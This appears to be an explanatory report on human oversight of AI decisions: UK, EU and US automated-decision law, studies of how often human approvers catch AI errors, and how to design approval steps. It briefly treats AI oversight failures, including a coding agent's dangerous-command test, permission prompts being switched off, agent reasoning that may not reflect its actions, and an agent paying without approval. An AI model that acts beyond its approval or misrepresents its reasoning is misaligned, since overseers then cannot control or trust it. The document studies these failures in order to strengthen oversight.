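The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whether involvement is meaningful depends, among other things, on how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes it as a move from "ban-with-exceptions"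 to "allow-with-safeguards". Firms may automate more significant decisions than before, provided they inform the person and let them comment, reach a human and contest the result. The limits remain tighter for sensitive data, so a life insurer that scores health records has less freedom than most firms.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, the draft proposes to define "decision" broadly, which makes it harder to argue that a score is only an input to a decision. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises what the law expects of the human: "active and genuine" involvement, the ability to influence the decision before it takes effect, and the authority to change it. Having a person hear appeals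 afterwards therefore does not make the original decision a human one.

The life insurer's employee acts before the commit point and may have full authority to reject a score. The case would depend on whether the employee's involvement is genuine, and agreeing with every score for a year, at 72 seconds a file, would be strong evidence that it is not. Such arrangements seem to be common. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight.

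### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the makers of AI systems, called providers, and on the firms that use them, called deployers. Its human oversight rules apply to systems on a high-risk list. The table applies each clause of the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* to the life insurer.

| Clause | What it requires | What it means for the 400 scores |
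|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | The employee needs a screen suited to checking, beyond a button to confirm |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Discriminatory premiums and refusals are among the risks |
| 3 | Measures match the risk, autonomy and context, and the provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | The vendor may specify review steps that the insurer has to carry out |
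| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | The employee should know which applicants it tends to score badly |
| 4(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | The employee should know that people tend to agree too easily |
| 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | The employee should know what a given score means |
| 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Rejecting a score must be possible in practice |
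| 4(e) | Overseers can intervene or stop the system safely | Someone must be able to halt the scoring |
| 5 | For remote biometric identification, two qualified people confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions | Not applicable |

The clauses that apply to the insurer require that people be able to intervene, but not that a person approve each score. An insurer could use straight-through processing for applications and still comply if trained staff monitored the system and could overrule or stop it. Article 22 of the GDPR would then apply to the individual decisions.

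Article 14 mainly binds the provider. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the insurer's duties as a deployer. The insurer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and an employee with 72 seconds per file arguably lacks the support. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. Proof of oversight is often weak. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* finds that teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

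The clause on automation bias has attracted particular criticism. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. For example, a training course can teach the life insurer's employee about automation bias, but the daily quota will still leave 72 seconds for each file.

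### Which business decisions the act reaches

The high-risk list covers few decisions in pricing, insurance, customs and legal work. The insurance rows below follow the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which also treat the list as exhaustive.

| Use of AI | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Setting ordinary retail prices | No |
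| Assessing risk or setting premiums for people's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Setting motor or home insurance premiums | No |
| Deciding whether an insurance claim is valid and how much to pay | No |
| Preparing an importer's customs declaration | No |
| Drafting a contract or brief for a client | No |
| Helping a judge, or in a similar way an arbitrator, apply the law to a case | Yes |

The border-control entries on the list concern people crossing a border, so they do not cover declarations about goods. The different treatment of health insurance premiums and claims is harder to justify. A wrongly denied claim for surgery may do more harm than a premium that is 10% too high, yet only setting the premium counts as high-risk. The Commission accepts that claims decisions might affect a customer's enjoyment of the insurance but treats them as a separate activity. Its May 2026 guidelines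 are a non-binding draft, so the Court of Justice could interpret the list differently.

Adding an approver does not take a system off the high-risk list because, the Commission reasons, a human reviewer cannot change what the system is for. Systems for narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt unless they profile people, and the reviewer's role can affect whether a system qualifies. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples from public benefits. A tool that summarises medical reports is exempt if the case handler must also review the relevant information in the reports. A chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about one applicant's eligibility is high-risk, even though the handler makes the final decision. Dividing the work among several agents does not avoid the high-risk classification either, because the draft guidelines treat agents that together serve a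 high-risk purpose as one system.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the oversight duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly or public authorities are to use them. A life insurer that launches its scoring system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without Article 14 ever applying.

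Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management. Firms must already support staff in learning about AI, but the Omnibus softened this duty, so they need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

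### Colorado, Connecticut and California

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions. Colorado passed a broad act in 2024, covering AI that was a substantial factor in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. The legislature postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, it replaced the act with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. Under the new act, a firm whose AI materially influenced an adverse decision must explain the decision, let the person correct wrong data, and offer human review where this is commercially reasonable.

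If Colorado's act covers the decision, the employee's 400 confirmations would not remove the applicant's rights, because the scores plainly influence the outcome. The act instead requires someone to look at the case again after a refusal.

Connecticut's Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act took effect on 1 October 2026. In *AI law is live in nine days*, Cueto (2026) warned insurance brokers that their clients thought a technology vendor was handling compliance. The act's provisions on automated decisions appear to concern employment, so they could matter if the 400 scores ranked job applicants, but they would not give a rejected life insurance applicant a right to a human decision.

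California's test is the closest to the European one, which asks whether a person really decided. The state's privacy regulations cover significant decisions in areas such as lending and employment, and firms already using automated decision-making technology must comply from 1 January 2027. Human review counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An employee who confirmed 400 loan scores a day would probably not meet the analysis requirement.

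### What is left to sector rules

These laws omit some details a firm needs to design an approval step. None of them limits the number of files per approver or specifies which documents the approver must open. Their closest requirement to a professional qualification is "competence", and a firm may have to wait for a court or regulator to decide what that means for a particular job.

Many decisions also fall outside these oversight rules. A wrong tariff code or a false citation in a brief can be expensive without being an automated decision about a person. A retailer can usually change thousands of prices without triggering any of the rules. Customs law, professional rules for lawyers and pricing statutes set the duties in these cases. Insurance also has its own rules, some of which specify who may deny a claim, and they can bind an insurer even if its claims system is not on the AI Act's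 high-risk list.

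## Do human approvers catch AI's mistakes, and how can a firm find out?

Approvers catch some of AI's mistakes and miss many others. In two tests from 2026, reviewers caught 14% and 44% of the errors that researchers had planted. The catch rate depends so much on the task, the kind of error and the reviewer's workload that a firm has to measure its own rather than rely on someone else's experiment. The rate at which approvers change proposals, which the firm's software probably already records, is a poor guide to how many mistakes they catch.

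### When adding a person helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

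The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When the person was better, the two together beat either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54. One research team found both outcomes using the same set-up and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI. Showing people explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

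Those experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier. AI now beats professionals at more tasks, so more approval steps probably resemble the hotel-review experiment than the bird experiment. Accuracy counts every error equally, though. An approver who stops one mistaken $20,000 payment but wrongly overrides two correct $60 refunds makes the process less accurate and still saves the firm money.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews medical trials that had mixed results. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, however, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and did 44% less reading. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at it, but a diagnosis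 that draws on a patient's whole history takes much longer to check. Many insurance and legal files are more like that diagnosis.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argued from the evidence of the time that people cannot reliably give the protection these policies assume. He also argued that the assumption creates a false sense of security and reduces the pressure on vendors and policymakers to answer for harm. The Swedish trial shows that his first point does not hold for every task. His second point applies to firms too, since a manager who trusts the approvers has less reason to insist on a better AI.

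### Professionals who hire and lend

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the larger experiments with professionals. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done at adding numbers, or how much the applicant had repaid in a lending game.

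About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told both AI groups which AI they had, and warned the generic AI's users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Working alone, they had favoured women, but with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. The AI influenced their choices, but they often rejected its advice. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as *algorithm aversion*, an unwillingness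 to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies at the Danish job portal Jobindex. Recruiters who looked at the AI's list and then searched for themselves produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than those produced by recruiters or the AI alone. Two differences from the Joint Research Centre's experiment may explain the better result. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, and they can look for evidence that the AI did not supply. But the recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the rest.

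### What happens when researchers plant errors

Planting a known error is the most direct way to test an approver. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test with 1,053 paid testers. They used the company's coding agent, which asks permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

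Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer guarding a real database may look harder. Still, these approvers would have added little to the automated check. It missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those. Having a person review the commands the check let through would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, unless seeing fewer requests had made people more careful.

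Experts did better in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI that rates teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often: 29% of those off by two points, 41% by three and 55% by four. A 10% false-alarm rate would be a heavy burden in a business where the AI is wrong 2% of the time. At these rates, experts reviewing 10,000 cases would object to 88 wrong proposals and 980 correct ones.

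The experts also often kept their own ratings unchanged after spotting a problem. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's rating was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. A firm should therefore count an error as caught only if the approver stopped it.

Auditors can make the opposite mistake. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, describes two experiments in which auditors who felt that AI threatened to make their skills inadequate protected themselves by discounting good advice that specialists had based on AI. An approver with that attitude might catch more errors but would also overturn more correct proposals. None of these experiments tested claims handlers, underwriters or customs clerks, who could catch a larger or smaller share of errors.

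### Automation bias

Automation bias can develop when a machine is usually right. For example, a claims handler might begin by comparing each proposed payment with the repair quote. The first 50 proposals are correct, so the comparisons have taken hours and changed nothing. The handler starts opening the quote only when a proposal looks odd, and so approves a wrong one that looks like all the others. Even a handler who opens the quote may explain away a discrepancy because the machine has been right so far.

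The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between missing a problem that the system failed to flag and acting on its wrong advice. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort, and when they thought well of AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes another experiment, in which people checking facts online gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall but put in less effort when the AI was confident. This saves effort on easy cases, but it also means that people hardly check the AI's confident errors.

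Wrong AI advice can make professionals much less accurate. Sánchez reports on 27 radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestion was right and between 20% and 46%, depending on their experience, when it was wrong. A study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

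Other studies have found less automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer, and the evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did their usual work. This is encouraging for firms, although the radiologists were also doing their usual work. Training in AI may not be enough either, since Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had been trained in AI.

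### Anchoring on the first number

Anchoring affects even approvers who check the AI's work. Suppose the AI proposes $2,400 for a car repair that should cost the insurer $3,200. The approver sees $2,400 first and considers whether it is reasonable. One part looks underpriced, so the approver adds $300 and stops there because $2,700 seems defensible. Had the approver started from the garage's quote, the same knowledge might have led to $3,200. More generally, people agree with an AI's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

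People may find it harder to move away from an initial number when they think it came from a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score. Silicon Canals describes a version in which the work was worth eight, the score was five, and the screen showed everything needed to see the mistake. Some of the 1,339 teachers read that another teacher had given the score, and others that an AI had. According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, the teachers were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand if they thought it came from AI. Both groups started from the same wrong number, so anchoring alone cannot explain the difference.

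Partial corrections like this are awkward for an insurer to record. The approver who raised the repair figure from $2,400 to $2,700 changed a wrong proposal, so the software will log a successful intervention even though the customer is still $500 short.

### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Researchers have documented this *prevalence effect* in radiology and airport baggage screening.

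An approver has a usually unconscious sense of how suspicious a case must look to be worth objecting to. If one proposal in four is wrong, odd-looking cases are often errors and the approver objects readily, but if only one in fifty is wrong, most odd-looking cases are fine and the approver learns to let them pass, including some that are errors. The approver also raises fewer false alarms, and so may even seem to be improving.

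Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them, even though they knew the percentage in advance. Training doesn't seem to solve the problem, since newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets in a 2013 experiment cited in *Too Much of the Same* (2026). Errors in a firm's AI proposals may be much rarer than one in ten, though a claims file gives an approver more information than a picture of a cell.

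A more accurate AI can therefore lower the share of errors that approvers catch, sometimes by enough to leave customers worse off. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and its approvers catch 80% of the errors, so 1% of cases end in an error. If a new version is wrong in only 2% of cases, but the approvers relax and catch 40% of the errors, then 1.2% of cases end in an error.

Some relaxation in checking is sensible, however. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who keeps checking until another minute would save less than a minute of later work on average. In its example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, then ten minutes to fix if the reviewer catches it or 600 minutes if it gets through. The reviewer should then check until the chance of an undetected error falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, whatever the initial chance. The table applies the formula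 to four error rates.

| AI's error rate | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Cases in which an error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

Cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to 1% saves this reviewer more than 11 minutes a case, but customers receive just as many errors as before. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless.

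Reviewers miss more errors when they believe the AI is more accurate than it is. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer in place of a person. When it had the true error rate for the drafts, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. A human approver might get the same false belief from a vendor's brochure.

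### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* happens when people face so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent accept 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of its plans.

These two figures do not prove inattention, because most of the requests are probably harmless and a user may reject a plan as a matter of taste. The test with the dangerous command is better evidence. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Part of the fall may reflect which testers reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get there sooner. But the automated check, which is not subject to fatigue, stayed at the same level throughout.

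Many users eventually stop approving each action. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about typed commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who rely on agents for long enough can also lose the skill they need to check them.

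### Why the override rate is not enough

The *override rate* is the share of all AI proposals, right or wrong, that an approver changes or rejects. It is easy to collect but can be a misleading measure of vigilance. The table compares two approvers who each review 10,000 proposals, of which 2% are wrong. Ana catches 60% of the errors and overturns 1% of the correct proposals. Ben catches 10% of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct proposals.

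| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals stopped | 120 | 20 |
| Correct proposals overturned | 98 | 196 |
| Total overrides | 218 | 216 |
| Override rate | 2.18% | 2.16% |
| Errors that take effect | 80 | 180 |

Both approvers have an override rate of 2.2% on a manager's dashboard, but Ben lets through more than twice as many errors as the other approver and wrongly overrides twice as many good decisions.

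More data of the same kind will not separate them. With the symbols from the cost rule, where p is the AI's error rate, d the catch rate and f the chance of overturning a correct proposal, the override rate is:

**r = p·d + (1 − p)·f**

Suppose the firm knows for certain that r is 2.2% and p is 2%. These figures fit an approver who catches nothing if f is 2.24%, and one who catches everything if f is 0.20%. Every catch rate in between also fits, with a different value of f, so the firm can't work out the catch rate from the override rate, even when it knows p.

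The override rate becomes informative when it is very low. An approver cannot stop more errors than they make overrides, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the AI's error rate (r ÷ p). If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the approver changes 0.5% of its proposals, the catch rate is at most 25%. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, because Ben could meet it by rejecting more files at random.

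Asking approvers how sure they are does not help a firm much either in finding out whether they catch mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an AI agent's work on a redesigned screen found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a mistake that the firm deliberately puts into the review queue and removes before it can take effect. Because the firm knows which proposals are wrong, it can directly measure the share that approvers catch.

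The firm might start with mistakes its AI has made, such as a misread date or an overlooked exclusion. It builds test files around them with invented customers, so that the tests don't delay real claims. The software marks these files and blocks the payment or letter even if the approver accepts the proposal. The firm mixes the test files into the normal queue and counts how many the approvers stop. Telling staff about the tests is fair, as long as nobody can tell which files are tests.

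If approvers stop 70 of 100 seeded errors, their estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 78%. If they stop 280 of 400, the interval narrows to about 65% to 74%, so quadrupling the number of seeded errors roughly halves the interval's width. A single approver who stops 7 of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%, so a firm should not promote or dismiss anyone on that evidence.

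The result of a test can depend more on which errors are planted than on who the approvers are. In *EduPanel*, the same experts would have scored 29% if the planted errors were off by two points and 55% if they were off by four. A firm that plants only glaring mistakes will overestimate how many errors its approvers catch. It should plant errors of the same types and sizes as those in its real cases, and report the catch rate for expensive errors separately.

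Seeding can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. A team that handles 5,000 claims a month with a 2% error rate sees 100 real errors. If the firm adds 100 seeded errors that month, nearly 4% of the files contain an error, and the team will probably catch a larger share than usual because of the prevalence effect. Spreading the 100 test files over a year would barely change the error rate. The firm should also spread them over the working day, because a test at nine in the morning reveals little about how well a reviewer checks the three-hundredth file.

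A firm may, however, want test cases to change how approvers behave. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images, and the platform mixed in test images on which users received immediate feedback. When the share of cancerous cells among the test images was 50% instead of 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. Planting errors frequently and giving approvers feedback may thus improve their catch rate as well as measure it, but they would also wrongly flag more correct proposals, which would harm some customers.

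### Blind re-review

Seeded errors only cover mistakes that somebody has thought of. To find others, a firm can have a second qualified reviewer redo a random sample of finished cases from the original documents. The reviewer doesn't see the AI's proposal or the first approver's decision, which prevents anchoring. When the two decisions differ, a third person decides which was right, since the second reviewer also makes mistakes.

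The sample has to include accepted proposals, because the missed errors are among them. In Ana's 10,000 cases, for example, the firm re-reviews all 218 of her overrides and finds that 120 were justified. It then samples 2,000 of the 9,782 proposals she accepted and finds 16 errors, which suggests about 78 among all the accepted proposals. Her estimated catch rate is 120 ÷ (120 + 78), or about 61%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate is probably between 49% and 73%.

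That range is wider than the one from 100 seeded errors, and it took 2,218 re-reviews. Seeding therefore takes less work to measure a catch rate. Re-review is still worth doing because it also measures the AI's own error rate and the rate of wrong overrides, and it finds real errors that the firm can still correct. It can also supply the realistic examples that seeding needs.

### How many clean cases are enough?

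If a firm re-reviews 300 random cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, but some errors may remain. The calculation starts from the chance that n random cases are all correct, which is (1 − q)ⁿ if the true error rate is q. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

If a firm finds one error in 300 cases, it can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1.6%, a weaker result than if it had found none. It can't discard that case and restart the count unless it has fixed the cause of the error.

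The rule also assumes that the checkers would have noticed any error, so ordinary approvals can't serve as the evidence. Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time and Ben, the approver, catches 10% of its errors. About six of every 300 proposals will be wrong, and there is a 55% chance that he stops none of them. A manager who then counted all 300 as correct would conclude that the error rate was below 1%, when it was 2%.

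Lower error rates take more cases to demonstrate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Testing whether an AI's confidence scores are accurate can be even harder. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that, for such a test to be precise relative to the error rate, the number of cases with known answers must grow at least with the inverse square of that rate. An AI with a tenth of the errors then needs about a hundred times as many cases. Having a second AI judge the first does not remove the need for known answers, because without them the worst-case error in the estimate remains large.

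### When to loosen or tighten approval

The firm can now put its own measurements into the cost rule. In the earlier example of a $20,000 payment, the AI was wrong 2% of the time, so an approver who caught every error would prevent an average loss of $400 per case. Review, delay and wrong overrides cost $59.60 per case. Approval therefore saves money if the approver catches more than about 15% of errors (59.60 ÷ 400).

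If approvers stop 70 of 100 seeded errors, even the bottom of the range, 60%, is far above 15%, and the firm should keep the approval step. If they stop 10, the range is about 5% to 17%, and the step probably costs more than it saves. The firm should then tighten the step, for instance by giving each approver fewer files, and test again. It should not abolish the step, because the AI's errors would go on costing it money. If the catch rate stays low, the firm needs a different safeguard or a better AI. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, likewise argues that nobody should rely on human oversight that has failed its test.

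Before a firm loosens approval, it needs evidence about the AI's own error rate, because good approvers do not make the AI's proposals any better. For the $20,000 payment, the firm needs about 600 re-reviews, none of which finds an error, to show that the error rate is below the break-even point of 0.5%. It could then release payments of that kind without approval and keep re-reviewing a sample. It should test each kind of case separately, since 600 correct payments to regular suppliers are not evidence that the AI handles payments to new ones correctly. Where the law requires a person to decide, the firm has to keep the approval step however low the error rate is.

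A high rate of wrong overrides is another reason to loosen the approval requirement. If the approver overturned 10% of correct $20,000 payments instead of 1%, the cost of approval would rise from $59.60 to $236 per case. That is nearly all of the $240 that approval saves when the approver catches 60% of mistakes. The firm might then let the approver query a payment but require evidence from the file to refuse it.

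It helps to set these thresholds before the results come in, while nobody knows whose workload or budget they will affect. When the AI changes, the firm should also retest its approvers, because people who learned to trust the old version may equally trust a new one that makes different mistakes.

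## How is an approval step built so that it is more than a click?

An approver can stop a wrong proposal only if they see the evidence, have time to weigh it and can prevent the action. Most of that depends on how the firm designs the approval process.

Suppose a bakery's roof leaks after a storm and the owner makes an insurance claim. The insurer's AI agent proposes paying a roofer $20,000. The right amount is $14,000, because some of the tiles had cracked a year earlier. The table follows the claim through the eight stages of an approval step.

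| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Claim form, photographs, policy, roofer's quote | An amount, a payee and the evidence for them | The agent overlooks last year's photograph |
| Automatic checks | The proposal | Pass, block or flag | The rules test the paperwork but not the cause of the damage |
| Routing | Amount and type of claim | A named approver | The approver is away or knows nothing about roofs |
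| File | The proposal and its sources | One screen with documents behind it | It holds only the agent's summary |
| Judgement | The file | Accept, change or reject | The approver anchors on $20,000 or hurries |
| Reason | The decision | A sentence citing a fact from the file | The approver types "looks fine" |
| Execution | The approved version | A payment | The agent pays a different amount, or pays without approval |
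| Log | All of the above | A record that others can check | It shows a click but not what the approver saw |

### Before the approver sees the claim

The agent should submit its proposal in separate fields, such as amount, payee and policy number, because ordinary software cannot reliably check a paragraph of prose. Fixed rules can then confirm that the policy covered the day of the storm, that the quote adds up and that nobody has already paid the claim. It makes sense to run these checks before a person reviews the claim. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* uses the same order for changes to AI agents, so that reviewers spend no time on changes that fail the automatic checks.

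Microsoft's Agent Control Specification provides for such checks at eight points in an agent's work, including just before it uses a tool. Each check can allow the action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it. The specification also covers what happens when a check fails to run properly. For a $20,000 payment, the safe response is to stop the payment, since otherwise an outage would remove the control without anyone noticing.

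A claim for damaged tiles can pass every rule and still be wrong about what damaged them. If the screen shows a row of green ticks, the approver may take them as evidence that the claim is sound. Labels that state what was and wasn't checked are safer, such as "policy in force: checked" and "cause of damage: not checked".

Routing uses authority limits to pick someone who may commit $20,000, but a high limit does not make that person a good judge of roofs. Mitchell and colleagues would also require that approvers have the expertise to evaluate the output and gain nothing from approving it. A manager whose bonus depends on closing claims quickly would not meet the second condition.

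### The approver's file

AWS warns that review becomes a formality when approvers see only the proposed action. It advises firms to store the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences before they notify the approver. IMDA, by contrast, wants approval requests to be short, without long logs. A firm can satisfy both with one screen that links each figure to the page of the document it came from.

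The file has to include the source documents because a summary leaves out whatever the agent missed. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, gives an example from choosing hospitals for a clinical trial. One component reads the study's requirements correctly and another retrieves the right enrolment history, but the hand-off between them omits each site's current capacity, so the resulting ranking is misleading. The bakery's file should therefore show the date of each document and list any that are missing.

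The strongest fact against the recommendation, here last year's photograph of cracked tiles, should appear beside it. A recommendation comes with the evidence in its favour, and an approver who reads only that evidence has little reason to object. The agent that overlooked the photograph can't supply it, so a separate search has to look for contrary facts, using fixed rules or a second AI instructed to argue against the payment. If the search finds nothing serious, the field for objections should stay empty, because approvers will learn to skip it if every file carries a trivial objection.

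The file should also give the consequences of an error in each direction. Overpaying costs the insurer $6,000, while wrongly refusing to pay might keep the bakery closed for weeks. With this information, the approver can judge how much effort the claim deserves and which mistake to worry about more.

IMDA suggests showing a confidence score as well. That seems unwise unless the firm has tested the scores, because a high score discourages checking even when the AI is wrong. IMDA also cautions that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, which is a good reason to place that reasoning below the documents.

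### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The order in which the approver sees the AI's figure and the documents affects the result. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people made an estimate after seeing a number and background information, in one order or the other. Their estimates covered on average 51% of the distance from that number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% when the background came first. If the same percentages applied to the bakery, its approver would settle on about $16,900 after seeing the AI's $20,000 first and about $15,900 after reading the documents first, both well above $14,000.

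A stricter design hides the AI's amount until the approver has entered one, but the AI's figure still influences the approver once it appears. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue images, made with and without AI advice. With advice, their estimates moved about halfway from their own figure to the AI's, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. An approver who had entered $14,000 might end up at about $17,000. Moving halfway is reasonable if the two figures are equally reliable, but here it would cost the insurer $3,000. The software should keep the first figure and ask for a reason if the approver changes it. It could also send large differences to a colleague, so that the approver isn't tempted to choose an amount in between.

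Having approvers judge a case before they see the AI's answer suits decisions that call for an estimate or a classification, where errors are expensive and the approver is about as good as the AI or knows something it doesn't. It wastes time when the answer is easy to check. Confirming that a policy contains the clause the AI cites takes seconds, but finding the clause unaided might take half an hour. If the AI is much more accurate than the approver, judging first may only give the approver a worse answer to defend. A firm could require this step for cases above a certain amount and for a random sample of smaller ones.

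### Forced thinking and explanations

Judging first is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, a design that interrupts quick acceptance to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. It describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they first had to consider why the advice might be wrong. Ordinary explanations of the advice worked less well. The most effective designs were often the ones that users found frustrating or cumbersome, which gives an approver who handles claims all day a reason to look for a way around them.

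The benefit also varies with the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews evidence that, in one-off decisions, forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

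Explanations can even increase acceptance of wrong advice. Across five studies with 731 participants, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. The firm should therefore show the AI's answer next to the relevant document when that document can settle the matter quickly. If checking is as much work as doing the task, an explanation adds little, and it is more useful to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the AI's answer.

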